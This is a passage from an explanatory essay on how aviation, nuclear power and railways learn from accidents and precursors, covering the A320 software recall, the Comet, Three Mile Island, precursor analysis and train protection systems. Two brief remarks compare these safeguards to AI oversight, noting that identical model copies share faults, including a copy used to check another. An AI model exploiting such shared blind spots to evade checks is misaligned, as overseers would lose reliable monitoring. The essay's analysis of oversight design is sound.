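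Without a legal order, one airline's lesson can easily stay with that airline. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reports that after an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that British Airways had recommended a change to the Concorde's water deflector in 1995. Air France had not made the change. Whether or not it would have prevented the crash, the two airlines had reached different conclusions about what the same design needed.

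The repair for most of the A320s was to return to the previous software, L103+, and Airbus allowed three working hours for each aircraft. American Airlines had 209 affected aircraft, and the work was expected to take about two hours on many of them, according to Fortune (2025). The FAA estimated the labour at $255 per aircraft, or about $140,000 for the roughly 550 US aircraft that might need it. This excludes the cost of parts and lost flights. All Nippon Airways cancelled 65 flights on one day, while easyJet and Wizz Air cancelled none.

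On 1 December, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 aircraft still needed work. The order had come 29 days after the JetBlue flight, and changing nearly every affected aircraft took about three more days. That speed depended heavily on standard parts, which let one set of instructions cover thousands of aircraft. Technicians could load the software by cable in the cockpit, but some older aircraft needed a different computer, which took longer.

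### Checking the repair

Under Airbus' instructions, technicians read the part number of each computer before they start. After loading L103+, they read the software's part number to confirm that it loaded correctly. The airline reports the result to Airbus within a week. EASA also banned airlines from installing an affected computer in a repaired aircraft, which could otherwise happen months later if someone took an old one from the spare parts.

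These checks confirm that an airline installed the right software, but not that Airbus was right about the cause. If no A320 repeats JetBlue's sudden descent for a year, that will be fairly weak evidence that Airbus was right, because the fault was so rare that it might not have recurred in that time even without the fix.

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order in July 2026, this time after a consultation. It identifies the affected computers by part number, allows airlines to install suitable later ones, and requires changes to the flight manual.

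### Why Airbus could act before it was sure

Airbus judged that no earlier software for this computer had the weakness, so it could remove the suspected danger by going back to L103+, without proving exactly how L104 had failed. The old software was still compatible because the rest of the aircraft had changed so little. L104 had introduced a problem that its predecessor didn't have, and Littlewood and Strigini objected to treating every repair as perfect because of this risk.

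However, the recall may have removed features meant to make some aircraft safer, because Airbus had installed L104 on them to support a package called "Safety Beyond Standard". Airbus also had to tell crews how the change would affect them.

The instruction to remove L104 helps only airlines that fly the A320. The more general lesson, that software should protect critical data against radiation, applies to every modern airliner. But EASA and the FAA had both published guidance on this years earlier. A general lesson can still apply after a design changes, but it may not prevent an accident if engineers don't apply it correctly to the new design.

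### The Comet and lessons for other designs

The lesson from the de Havilland Comet, the world's first jet airliner, helped other designs more than the Comet itself. The Comet entered service in 1952. In May 1953 one broke up in a storm near Calcutta, killing 43 people, and investigators blamed the weather. In January 1954 another broke up near Elba, killing 35. The British airline BOAC stopped flying its Comets while engineers modified everything they suspected. The Comets returned to service on 23 March, and sixteen days later another broke up near Naples, killing 21.

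Engineers at Farnborough then put a Comet fuselage in a tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the water pressure inside it to imitate flights. The fuselage burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including the real ones it had made before the test. Repeated pressure had cracked the metal near the corner of an opening in the cabin. Wreckage from Elba also showed metal fatigue.

De Havilland had tested for fatigue, and its test section lasted about 18,000 pressure cycles. But engineers had previously used the same section for a strength test at much higher pressure, which stretched the metal around the openings and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in aircraft carrying passengers. This illustrates Downer's point that a test resembles real life only in the ways testers think to copy.

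The original Comet never returned to airline service. The explanation of its failure was more useful to the designers of later aircraft, including the Comet 4, the Boeing 707 and the Douglas DC-8. These all had pressurised cabins with openings in a metal skin, so fatigue was a danger to them too. Boeing, for example, reinforced the 707's fuselage to keep cracks from spreading far.

Airbus could go back to an earlier version, but de Havilland had none, and modifying everything that looked suspicious had failed. Knowing which part to remove can be enough to fix a fleet of identical aircraft, but the designer of a different aircraft usually needs to know why the part failed.

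### Which accidents teach airlines most

Airlines also have to learn from their own mistakes, and some do it better than others. Haunschild and Sullivan studied 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997 to find out whether airlines learn more from events with varied causes or simple ones.

They sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and maintenance error, and measured variety with the formula

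variety = −Σ P × ln P

where P is the share of causes in each category, and Σ means adding up the results for all the categories. An accident with a single cause scores 0. One with four causes, each in a different category, scores 1.39. The researchers then tested whether an airline's variety score over the previous three years predicted its later rate of accidents and incidents. They controlled for other influences, including the airline's size, age and number of earlier events.

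Airlines improved more after events with more varied causes. When the variety of causes within each event was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between airlines), the later rate was lower by about 0.88 events per 100,000 departures. For the variety of causes across all of an airline's events, the difference was about 1.66. Both differences are large compared with the average rate of 4.07.

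An airline executive gave the researchers an example of why this might happen. One of the airline's pilots took off without de-icing the aircraft. Within a year, a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on the engines, which then lost their oil in flight. Both the pilot and the crew were hurrying in a company that put great emphasis on leaving on time, although their mistakes looked unrelated. If only one of the accidents had happened, the airline could have blamed one careless person.

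Making more errors of one type did not generally lead airlines to make fewer of that type later, except in accidents with only one cause.

Airlines with more varied experience later had fewer errors by pilots, flight attendants, ground crews and maintenance staff, but no fewer equipment faults. This makes sense if airlines mostly improve how people work, while manufacturers and regulators deal with the equipment. It also suggests that much of what an airline learns doesn't depend directly on a particular aircraft design.

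There are some important limits:

- The researchers measured learning by a later fall in the event rate. They didn't observe what each airline changed.
- The benefit of variety across events applied mainly to airlines with few types of aircraft. It is tempting to credit their more uniform fleets, but Haunschild and Sullivan think simpler organisations are better at using complicated information. These airlines also had more room to improve, with 7.42 events per 100,000 departures against 2.82 at airlines with more types.
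- Experience seemed to lose some of its value with age. The calculations fitted best when they used only the previous three years and gave recent events more weight, although the main findings changed little when the researchers included older ones.

The airlines with many types of aircraft did improve as the whole industry gained experience. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that these airlines may have had better access to information about other airlines' accidents, or that regulators may have put more pressure on them.

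### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss is a precursor that luck kept from becoming an accident. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) tests whether near misses led to fewer accidents at US airlines from 1990 to 2007. It compares each airline with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between airlines.

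Airlines improved after accidents, whether their own or other airlines', and after obviously dangerous near misses, but not after near misses that seemed harmless. Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) reports that airlines paid attention to fires on board and ice on the wings, which had caused accidents before. They paid less attention to an aircraft that rolled along a runway when it should have been stationary, because that had not yet led to an accident.

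The most useful warnings may be about accidents that have never happened. Madsen advised airlines to look again at events that the industry once considered unacceptable but that have since become common.

People can even become less careful after a near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen tend to underestimate the danger next time and take more risks, according to a summary quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, gives the example of nurses who break infection-control rules without anyone falling ill. They may conclude that the rules leave plenty of room for error, rather than that they should be more careful. That confidence can be fatal to them if a more dangerous disease such as Ebola arrives.

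The nurses' reasoning is partly right. Each harmless mistake is slight evidence that such mistakes are usually harmless, but people tend to give it far too much weight. By the same standard as the rule of three, ten harmless mistakes in a row can't rule out a one in four chance of infection from each mistake. Those ten mistakes are also evidence only about the diseases present at the time.

The JetBlue flight could have looked like a success too. The autopilot corrected the aircraft within seconds, and the rest of the flight was uneventful. If everyone had worn a seat belt, the same movement might have injured nobody. Madsen and colleagues' results suggest that airlines would then have been less likely to learn from the incident.

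## How nuclear operators learn from events short of an accident

Severe reactor accidents are too harmful to learn from by trial and error, and too rare for counting them to show how likely they are. The calculated chance of core damage, in which the fuel overheats and starts to break up or melt, is between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 a year for a typical reactor, according to Sornette, Maillart and Kröger in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the chance is no higher than one in 10,000 a year would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage. The 95 reactors in the United States would need more than 300 years to accumulate that many.

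Operators and regulators therefore study the much more common events in which something went wrong but the core survived.

### Event reports and unplanned shutdowns

US law requires nuclear plants to report any failure of a safety function. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, describes compliance as "virtually absolute", partly because the government inspectors on site would notice a missing report. The first systematic review covered about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979. Analysts looked for warning signs such as two failures at once or a complete loss of outside electricity, and identified 169 accident precursors, fewer than 1% of the reports.

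Unplanned shutdowns are a simpler indicator. A reactor shuts down automatically if its instruments detect a safety problem. This protects the reactor, but it also puts heavy stress on equipment and can lead to other failures. US reactors had more than 500 of these shutdowns in 1985 and about 50 in 2007, according to the NRC. Even 50 a year is enough to show a trend, whereas meltdowns are too rare to show one.

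The indicator has weaknesses. Shutdowns cost money, so operators have reasons other than safety to avoid them. An operator could also reduce the number of shutdowns by making the triggers less sensitive, which would not make the reactor safer.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio was running at 9% power when a false signal cut off the water to one of its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open, according to the NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, and cooling water escaped through it.

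The instruments made this hard to recognise. The operators watched the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling system. As pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed water into the tank. The level rose although the reactor was losing water. The operators thought there was too much water, so they cut back the pumps that were adding emergency cooling water. After 20 to 25 minutes, they realised that the relief valve was open, and they closed a second valve behind it, called the block valve. The event had no serious consequences.

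The NRC's record lists three corrections, all concerning equipment at Davis-Besse: monitoring for false signals, planning extra alarms, and installing a relay that was missing from the valve's control circuit. None included guidance for operators at other plants on what to do if the water level rose while the pressure fell.

Several engineers saw the wider danger. In November 1977, Joe Kelly of Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the reactor, suggested that the company warn its customers. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, a colleague replied that the operators had done the right thing because everything had turned out fine. Airlines make the same mistake when they treat a near miss as a success.

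The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* describes three more warnings, all from more than a year before the accident, that nobody passed on to the other plants. Another Babcock & Wilcox memo said that if the same event happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would lose its covering of water. An NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this error. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, analysed the problem and sent the results to both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC.

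On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, which was running at nearly full power. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They saw the high water level and cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak lasted more than two hours, and part of the core melted.

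The Commission concluded that the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators had left the emergency cooling alone. They needed to be warned that a high water level in the pressurizer doesn't prove that the reactor has enough water. The two reactors were so similar that the warning from Davis-Besse applied almost unchanged to Three Mile Island. But nobody was responsible for making sure it reached Three Mile Island, whereas EASA and the FAA later had that responsibility for the A320 software.

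Relief valves continued to fail. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists relief valves that failed to close at Davis-Besse in 1985 and at the Turkey Point plant in Florida in 1986. Both times, operators stopped the leak by closing the block valve. Two events can't prove that better training was the reason, but they show that operators can prevent an accident even when an equipment fault keeps recurring.

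### Calculating how close an event came to an accident

In the summer of 1979, the NRC began **precursor analysis**, which estimates the chance that an event would have gone on to damage the core. Analysts draw an **event tree** that starts with what went wrong and branches at each remaining protection according to whether it works or fails. They multiply the probabilities along each path and add the results for the paths that end in core damage.

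The NRC drew a tree like this for Davis-Besse. The simpler one below uses invented probabilities and starts with a relief valve stuck open at full power. The emergency pumps have a 99% chance of starting, the operators have a 90% chance of leaving them running, and there is a 90% chance that someone closes the block valve in time. The core survives if it gets enough emergency cooling or if someone closes the block valve in time.

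| Pumps start? | Operators leave them running? | Block valve closed in time? | Chance | Core damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either | 0.8910 | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.0891 | No |
| Yes | No | No | 0.0099 | Yes |
| No | – | Yes | 0.0090 | No |
| No | – | No | 0.0010 | Yes |

If an analyst records the broken valve but not the operators' mistake, the chance of core damage is 0.0099 + 0.0010, or about 1.1%. But the operators at Davis-Besse did cut back the cooling. Analysts treat a failure that happened as certain, while allowing that the protections that worked might have failed. On that basis, only the block valve could still prevent core damage, and the chance rises to 10%, about nine times the estimate that omits the operators' mistake.

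The NRC counts an event as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. Analysts can also apply the method to equipment that was broken when nobody needed it. Suppose a backup generator fails its monthly test and may have been broken since the previous one, and the plant's other generator was out of service for maintenance on five of those days. The plant may then have had no working backup generator on those five days, even though the failed test and the maintenance would each look minor if reported separately.

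Ranking events this way corrects for luck, because a harmless event can score higher than one that injured someone. However, the tree includes only the failures that analysts have thought of. Sattison suggests checking whether noteworthy events fit somewhere on the tree. If one doesn't, the tree may be incomplete.

The method also depends on reactor design. The NRC's first event trees divided all US reactors into two basic types. By 1994 it had 75 models for a fleet of just over 100 reactors. Sattison explains that a very specific model leaves too little operating data to evaluate events with confidence, while a very general one gives limited insight.

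### Peer review through INPO and WANO

After Three Mile Island, US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to evaluate one another's plants and share what they learned. Its reviewers look at how people run a plant and deal with workers and managers as well as senior executives. Blandford and May consider INPO a success in *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* (2012). INPO doesn't publish its ratings, but insurers use them to set premiums, so an operator with a bad rating pays more for insurance.

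The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) was formed after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 as a kind of global INPO. Blandford and May think it is weaker than INPO because it mostly shares information and has no real authority and no financial incentive comparable to INPO's. Operators give WANO detailed reports in confidence, which probably makes them more candid. But the IAEA has complained, according to *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019), that the world still lacks a common system for sharing reports of minor events.

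Peer review can also fail. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that corrosion had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. In places, only a steel lining three-eighths of an inch thick still held in the high-pressure cooling water. Both INPO and the NRC had missed the problem, partly because people hid evidence. Prosecutors charged two former employees and a contractor over the cover-up. The NRC's investigators also found that plants abroad had already had trouble with similar parts. Many people in the US industry did not know this, and some who did had wrongly decided that it did not apply to American reactors.

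Inspection methods improved because of Davis-Besse, and in 2003 they helped inspectors at the South Texas plant find signs of a leak at the bottom of a reactor vessel.

### The warnings before Chernobyl and Fukushima

Blandford and May found that all three major nuclear accidents had precursors, often at another site or in another country. Chernobyl's precursors occurred at reactors of the same type. An event at the Leningrad plant in 1975 pointed to problems with the design. In 1983, staff at Ignalina in Lithuania found that inserting the control rods, which should slow the reaction, could speed it up under some conditions. An international advisory group later concluded that the people who received this information had "essentially ignored" it.

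A flood at a French nuclear plant gave warning of the Fukushima accident eleven years earlier, although the plant had a different type of reactor. In December 1999 a storm flooded Le Blayais, on the Gironde estuary. The plant lost most of its power supplies, and water disabled some of the emergency cooling pumps, but diesel generators kept enough equipment running to cool the reactors. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the backup generating equipment at Fukushima, and three cores melted. Downer's general lesson about backup generators was therefore already available before the accident. Japan's regulator had also warned the operator, TEPCO, about its backup power.

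People in other countries tend to dismiss a nuclear accident by saying that they build or operate their reactors differently, or that they already understand the physics. Western engineers were right that Chernobyl's reactor was very different from theirs, and they had no reason to copy the repair to its control rods. But the more general lessons about training operators and giving them accurate information still applied to them.

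Cost also affects which lessons plants act on. Blandford and May found that plants more often acted on lessons that also improved efficiency, such as using standard procedures, than on lessons that required spending money to prevent a disaster that might never happen. At Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, the operator resisted for a time when the NRC told it to raise its flood protection to 1,014 feet above sea level. In June 2011 the Missouri River rose to nearly 1,007 feet, about two feet below the existing barriers.

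Hindsight makes warnings easy to find, so it is less impressive that all three accidents had precursors. After an accident, investigators can search thousands of old reports for one that resembles it. Very few of the 169 US precursors from 1969 to 1979 had much to do with what happened at Three Mile Island. Davis-Besse is the strongest case because engineers described the danger in writing before the accident.

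### How much safer did nuclear plants become?

Besides the fall in automatic shutdowns, the risk that a running US reactor would have an unplanned outage fell substantially after Three Mile Island. This decline is consistent with plants having learned from the accident, but every US plant faced the new rules at about the same time, and INPO began its work in the same period. Because no similar plants carried on as before, a comparison over time can't separate the effect of shared lessons from that of stricter rules, better equipment or more practice.

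Precursor analysis also suggests a large improvement. The NRC's analysts estimated 2.3 severe core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years for 1969–1979 and 0.16 for 1980–1981, about one-fourteenth as many. Sattison warns against reading long-term trends into such figures, because the NRC kept changing how it selected events and calculated their risk.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, looked at losses instead, using 174 accidents at nuclear facilities worldwide from 1946 to 2014 that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. The rate of accidents costing over $20 million fell from the 1970s, dropped sharply after Chernobyl, and has been roughly flat since about 1990. They put the rate since then at 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year, or about one accident a year worldwide.

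The typical accident in this group also became cheaper. The median loss was $283 million before 1980 and $77 million afterwards, although some of that fall may have come from better reporting of small accidents. The largest losses did not shrink in the same way. For accidents since 1980, the chance that a loss is at least x million dollars, given that it exceeds $20 million, is roughly

(20 ÷ x)^0.55

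A loss ten times as large is only about 3.5 times less common, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail. A single disaster can therefore cost more than all the others combined, and Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the total cost of the 174 accidents.

Sornette and colleagues, using a smaller set of 99 events, found that the rate of events fell by about 70% after Chernobyl, with no significant change in the relative frequency of large and small losses. Wheatley and colleagues found that large losses became more common relative to small ones around 1980, but found no such change after Chernobyl. Sornette and colleagues conclude that operators improved more at preventing accidents than at stopping them from getting worse. This is plausible, but with so few large losses, a moderate improvement at stopping accidents from getting worse could easily go unnoticed. The losses also include evacuation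 and clean-up costs, which depend on the plant's location and government decisions as well as on the reactor.

One paper compared the official risk calculations with the actual record. By its estimate, the world's reactors had run for 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. At the calculated rate of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, 1 to 1.5 accidents would be expected. There were three, counting Fukushima once. If accidents follow a Poisson distribution, the chance of three or more is 8% to 19%, so the record is only weak evidence that the calculations understated the risk.

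The evidence from large releases of radiation looks much stronger, but much of that strength depends on counting Chernobyl. The calculations implied 0.1 to 0.15 releases, and there were two, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the calculations were right, the chance of at least two was about 1% or less. But they were made for light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and to sustain the nuclear reaction. Chernobyl's reactor had a very different design, which used graphite to sustain the reaction. Without Chernobyl, there was one large release, and the chance of at least one was roughly 10% to 14%.

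### The latest US figures

*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists ten precursors at US plants in 2024. There were 74 between 2015 and 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. Hunter found no significant trend in the overall rate within that decade and takes this as a sign that oversight is working. But with about seven precursors a year, only a large change in the rate could be detected with confidence.

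Two of the 74 precursors, both involving a loss of outside electricity, accounted for about 65% of the calculated risk. Failures of emergency diesel generators caused or contributed to 16 precursors in the latest three years, matching the record set in 1990–1992. Plants depend on these generators when they lose outside electricity, so the combination deserves attention even though the total risk is low.

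The NRC also rates each reactor's performance. For 2025, 90 of 95 reactors were in the highest of five categories and the other five were in the second, according to the American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). A year earlier, 85 of 94 were in the highest, the American Nuclear Society reports. Future ratings may be harder to compare, because an executive order directs the NRC to revise its oversight and "reduce unnecessary burdens".

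### Shared lessons and shared faults in France

France built its reactors in a few standard series, and one company, EDF, runs them all. After the flood at Le Blayais, EDF and its advisers reviewed the risk of flooding for seven years. EDF then spent about €110 million improving the protection at most of the French plants at risk. The lesson spread well mainly because the plants had the same owner. Their standard designs mattered less, since a flood wall is just as useful for a different type of reactor.

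Standard designs can also put the same flaw in many reactors. In late 2021, EDF found cracks in the emergency cooling pipes of a reactor at Civaux. The cause was stress corrosion, in which metal under tension cracks in a corrosive environment. EDF shut down the other reactors in the same series to inspect them, and later found cracks in some reactors of another series. The inspections and repairs helped reduce France's nuclear output in 2022 to its lowest level in more than thirty years.

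The risk of cracking depended heavily on the shape of the pipes, which varied between series. Because reactors in a series shared a standard design, EDF knew where to look first, but it also had to take many reactors out of service at once. With a more varied fleet, EDF would probably have had to shut down fewer reactors, but it would have learned less about the others from finding cracks in one.

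Shared faults also make backup equipment less reliable. If two generators each fail independently once in 100 attempts, both will fail together once in 10,000. If they also share a fault that disables both once in 1,000 attempts, they will fail together about eleven times as often. Identical copies of an AI model are an extreme case, since a fault in the model is in every copy, including any copy used to check another's work.

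### New reactors without an operating record

In the 1960s, US regulators had to approve reactors before anyone had much experience of running them. The NRC's *No Undue Risk* describes how engineers imagined the worst accident that seemed credible, the sudden break of a large cooling pipe, and required the reactor to withstand it. They also added generous safety margins and several layers of protection. They could use this approach for a design with no operating record because it did not require them to know how often pipes break.

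Safety depended on anticipating the right accidents, but regulators concentrated so much on large breaks that they neglected small leaks and human error. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, commissioned by the US government, calculated that small leaks were much more likely than large breaks and could be just as serious. The Kemeny Commission noted that, given the study's figures, an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected in the more than 400 reactor-years that US plants had run by then.

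Engineers now calculate risk for new reactors as well. According to Sornette and colleagues, they put the chance of core damage in the EPR, a newer type of reactor built in Finland, at about two in a million per year. Confirming that by operating experience alone would take 1.5 million reactor-years, so the calculation has to rely on other evidence, including tests and the records of similar pumps and valves in older plants. As in any proven-in-use argument, those records are useful only if the parts work in similar conditions in the new reactor.

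Even after approving a design, regulators can order **backfits**, which are safety improvements to a plant that is already running. Humboldt Bay Unit 3 in California opened in 1962. By 1976, regulators had required 22 upgrades for problems that it shared with other plants and had raised another 42 safety issues specific to its unusual design. Downer's argument lacks a count of shared and design-specific problems, and Humboldt Bay provides a small example of one. About a third of its problems were shared, so other plants could help to solve them.

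## How railways turned repeated accidents into built-in protection

Train drivers sometimes miss a red signal and pass it, which railways call a **signal passed at danger**, or SPAD. According to Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, SPADs are never intentional and are very rare for any one driver, but trains meet so many red signals that a large railway still has many SPADs. Evans counted 224 fatal collisions and derailments in the EU, Norway and Switzerland between 1990 and 2010. Of the 167 with a known cause, 61 began with a SPAD, the most common cause.

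Most SPADs do no harm. European railways reported about 2,800 of them in 2019, and the train went past the "danger point", where a collision becomes much more likely, in only about a fifth of cases, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Safety Overview 2021* (2021). SPADs were easier to recognise as precursors than most of the events that nuclear analysts had to pick out of thousands of reports, because everyone knew what kind of accident a SPAD could lead to.

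### Protection against the driver's mistake

Railways had already dealt with a similar mistake by signallers. **Interlocking** connects signals to one another and to the points, the movable rails that switch trains between tracks, so that a signaller can't set conflicting routes for two trains. Protecting against drivers' mistakes was harder, but by the late 1980s electronics had made it possible. **Automatic train protection** (ATP) continuously checks a train's speed against the limits set by the track and signals, and applies the brakes if the train exceeds them.

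Automatic train protection (ATP) applies the brakes whether a driver missed a signal because of tiredness, distraction or sun glare. Nobody has to find out which it was. ATP also works for drivers who join the railway twenty years after it is installed. This makes it more like a safeguard around an AI model than a repair to the model itself.

### Why Britain first rejected ATP

British Rail, the state-owned operator, originally planned to install ATP everywhere, and set up two large pilot projects. By 1994 the pilots had shown that the equipment worked but was poor value for money. ATP would easily have passed a common test for railway changes, which requires the new system to be at least as safe as the old one. But the safety regulator told the transport minister that other investments would probably save more lives for the money, and in March 1995 the minister rejected ATP in favour of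 having the railways develop a simpler system.

That became the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which brakes a train if it approaches a red or caution signal too fast but doesn't supervise it continuously. In October 1999, before TPWS was in use across the network, a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and hit another train, killing 31 people. Britain fitted TPWS throughout the network in 2002 and 2003.

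The United States had a similar argument over its version of ATP, called Positive Train Control (PTC). Regulators rejected it as poor value, but two accidents it could have prevented then killed 9 people at Graniteville in 2005 and 25 at Chatsworth in 2008. Congress ordered railroads to install it by the end of 2015.

Evans compares the costs and safety benefits of all three systems over 20 years. The last column below shows the cost per death prevented, after subtracting the damage and disruption avoided and counting each injury as a fraction of a death.

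| System | Cost | Safety benefits | Benefits ÷ cost | Net cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British ATP | £482 million | £57 million | 0.12 | About £14 million |
| British TPWS | £550 million | £99 million | 0.18 | About £11 million |
| American PTC | $13.2 billion | $674 million | 0.05 | About $165 million |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the calculations treat future costs and benefits differently, but none of the systems has safety benefits that come close to covering its cost. In the ATP calculation, the British government valued preventing a death at £784,000. At that value, preventing the 31 deaths at Ladbroke Grove would be worth about £24 million, which is still too little to justify ATP on economic grounds.

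Lawmakers made two of the three systems compulsory anyway. Evans attributes such decisions partly to the belief that railways should prevent every preventable accident, which is especially persuasive when the victims are passengers who did nothing wrong. British law also leads railways to spend more than the calculations recommend. Under a 1949 judgment about a miner's death, an employer may omit a safety measure only if its cost is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. That made sense when the money at stake for a death was small. The miner's widow received £984, about £27,000 in 2009 prices. By 2009 the official value of preventing a death was about 60 times that, but the legal wording hadn't changed.

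The regulator's argument for spending the money elsewhere holds only if someone then spends it there. Level crossings were an obvious candidate, since accidents there kill far more people than train collisions do. Yet Evans found no fall in the number of fatal accidents at British level crossings between 1980 and 2009.

### What long-lived equipment contributed

Track, signals and trains stay in service for decades, so a protection system can prevent accidents for many years. The benefits of TPWS, spread evenly over 20 years, come to about £5 million a year. If Britain had replaced its signals and trains with incompatible ones every two years, and had needed to buy TPWS again each time, each pound spent would have produced about 2p of safety benefits instead of 18p.

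The long life of signals and trains also made the equipment more expensive to introduce, because engineers had to fit it to existing ones that weren't designed for it. A new device can take many years to reach a whole network, and preventable accidents can continue on the unprotected parts. In 2009, ATP covered 99% of track in the Netherlands and 47% in France, but only 4% in the UK, which relied on TPWS instead.

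Safety is also easier to measure on a stable railway. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) lists every fatal collision, derailment and overrun on the main lines since 1967, and classifies each by whether ATP could have prevented it. The preventable accidents include SPADs, some accidents caused by excess speed, and some in which a train hit the buffers at the end of a track.

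| Period | Train-kilometres | Preventable by ATP | Not preventable by ATP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–1991 | 10.7 billion | 28 | 42 |
| 1992–2001 | 4.6 billion | 4 | 5 |
| 2002–2019 | 10.0 billion | 0 | 2 |

At the 1992–2001 rate, almost nine preventable accidents would have been expected in Britain between 2002 and 2019, but there were none. By the rule of three, the rate in 2002–2019 was probably below 0.3 per billion train-kilometres, a limit about a third of the 1992–2001 rate.

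The accident record alone is fairly weak evidence that TPWS helped, because accidents that ATP couldn't have prevented also became about 80% rarer. If ATP-preventable accidents had fallen by the same proportion, Britain would have expected only 1.6 of them after 2001, and the chance of having none would have been about 20%. The better reason to think TPWS helped is that engineers know it brakes trains that would otherwise run past red signals.

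### The trend across Europe

Evans's figures for Europe show a similar improvement. Fatal collisions and derailments per train-kilometre fell by 5.6% a year from 1990 to 2019 (95% confidence interval 4.2% to 7.1%), according to a summary from PACTS, a British transport safety organisation. The estimated rate in 2019 was 0.85 per billion train-kilometres, 78% lower than in 1990.

SPADs caused 40% of these accidents in 1990–1999 but 21% in 2010–2019, according to ETSC's *European rail accident rate declined by 80% since 1990* (2021), which describes Evans's journal article. Evans attributes the fall to the spread of train protection. The earlier version of his article, which PACTS summarised, had found no change in the mix of causes. The later finding seems more plausible because Evans's 2013 counts already showed the share falling, from 41% of accidents with a known cause in the 1990s to 32%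 in 2000–2010. However, the cause of almost a third of the 1990s accidents was unknown, so the starting figure is uncertain.

If both the trend and the shares are right, the rate of fatal accidents caused by SPADs fell by more than 80% between the 1990s and the 2010s, while the rate for all other causes fell by more than half. Train protection could explain much of the difference. It also prevents some speeding accidents, but railways were clearly improving in other ways too.

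### Accidents since 2019

The European trend has looked worse since then. There were 18 fatal collisions and derailments in 2020–2022, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Report on Railway Safety and Interoperability in the EU 2024* (2024), which uses Evans's database. If the 2019 rate had continued, the expected number would have been just under 12, and the chance of 18 or more about 5%. The higher number could still be bad luck, but it would be surprising if the rate were still falling.

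More recent figures are mixed. Eurostat's *Railway safety statistics in the EU* (2025) shows that significant train collisions rose by 53% between 2021 and 2024, while derailments fell by 21%. These counts include accidents that killed nobody, and the pandemic reduced traffic in 2021. Of the 750 people who died in EU railway accidents in 2024, only 16 were passengers, and most were trespassers or people using level crossings.

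A single crash can still kill many passengers. In 2013 a derailment at Santiago de Compostela in Spain killed 79, which was 81% of passenger deaths on EU railways that year. A collision at Tempi in Greece killed 57 people in February 2023. Evans found no significant trend in deaths per fatal accident in Britain since 1967, with an average of about four. As with nuclear accidents, there is stronger evidence that rail accidents became rarer than that they became less severe.

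Britain's run without a fatal train collision has also ended. On 21 October 2024, a train that should have waited in a passing loop at Talerddig in Wales continued onto a single track and hit an oncoming train at about 30 miles per hour, according to the British rail accident investigators' *Annual Report for 2025*. One passenger died.

In January 2026, a high-speed train derailed at Adamuz in Spain and crossed into the path of another, and 46 people died. Signals had little to do with the disaster. According to Railway Gazette, the trains collided barely nine seconds after the derailment, which was too little time to stop a fast train. Spain's rail accident commission, CIAF, found notches on the derailed train's wheels that seemed to match the broken end of a rail.

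The rail at Adamuz had broken the evening before the derailment, according to a police report (Euronews, 2026). In November, experts blamed a faulty weld and sinking ground (Euronews, *Accident d'Adamuz*, 2026). Investigators said that detecting the break would "in all probability" have prevented the derailment, and warned that safety flaws remained (Sáiz-Pardo, *Adamuz accident investigators warn of risk of another tragedy*, 2026). The police concluded that Adif, which runs the track, had received warnings (RTVE, *La Guardia Civil señala fallos en la seguridad de la vía*, 2026).

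ATP would not have helped at Adamuz, because it deals with drivers' mistakes. Protection against one kind of accident can work very well and still leave people to notice and act on the warning signs of others. European railways could do more to share such warnings. Unlike aviation, they had no comprehensive EU-wide system for reporting safety incidents when the European Union Agency for Railways published its 2024 report. Reported SPADs rose by 5.4% a year from 2015 to 2019. The rise doesn't necessarily mean the equipment was failing, because train protection can make SPADs less dangerous without making them less common.

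### How American railroads learned

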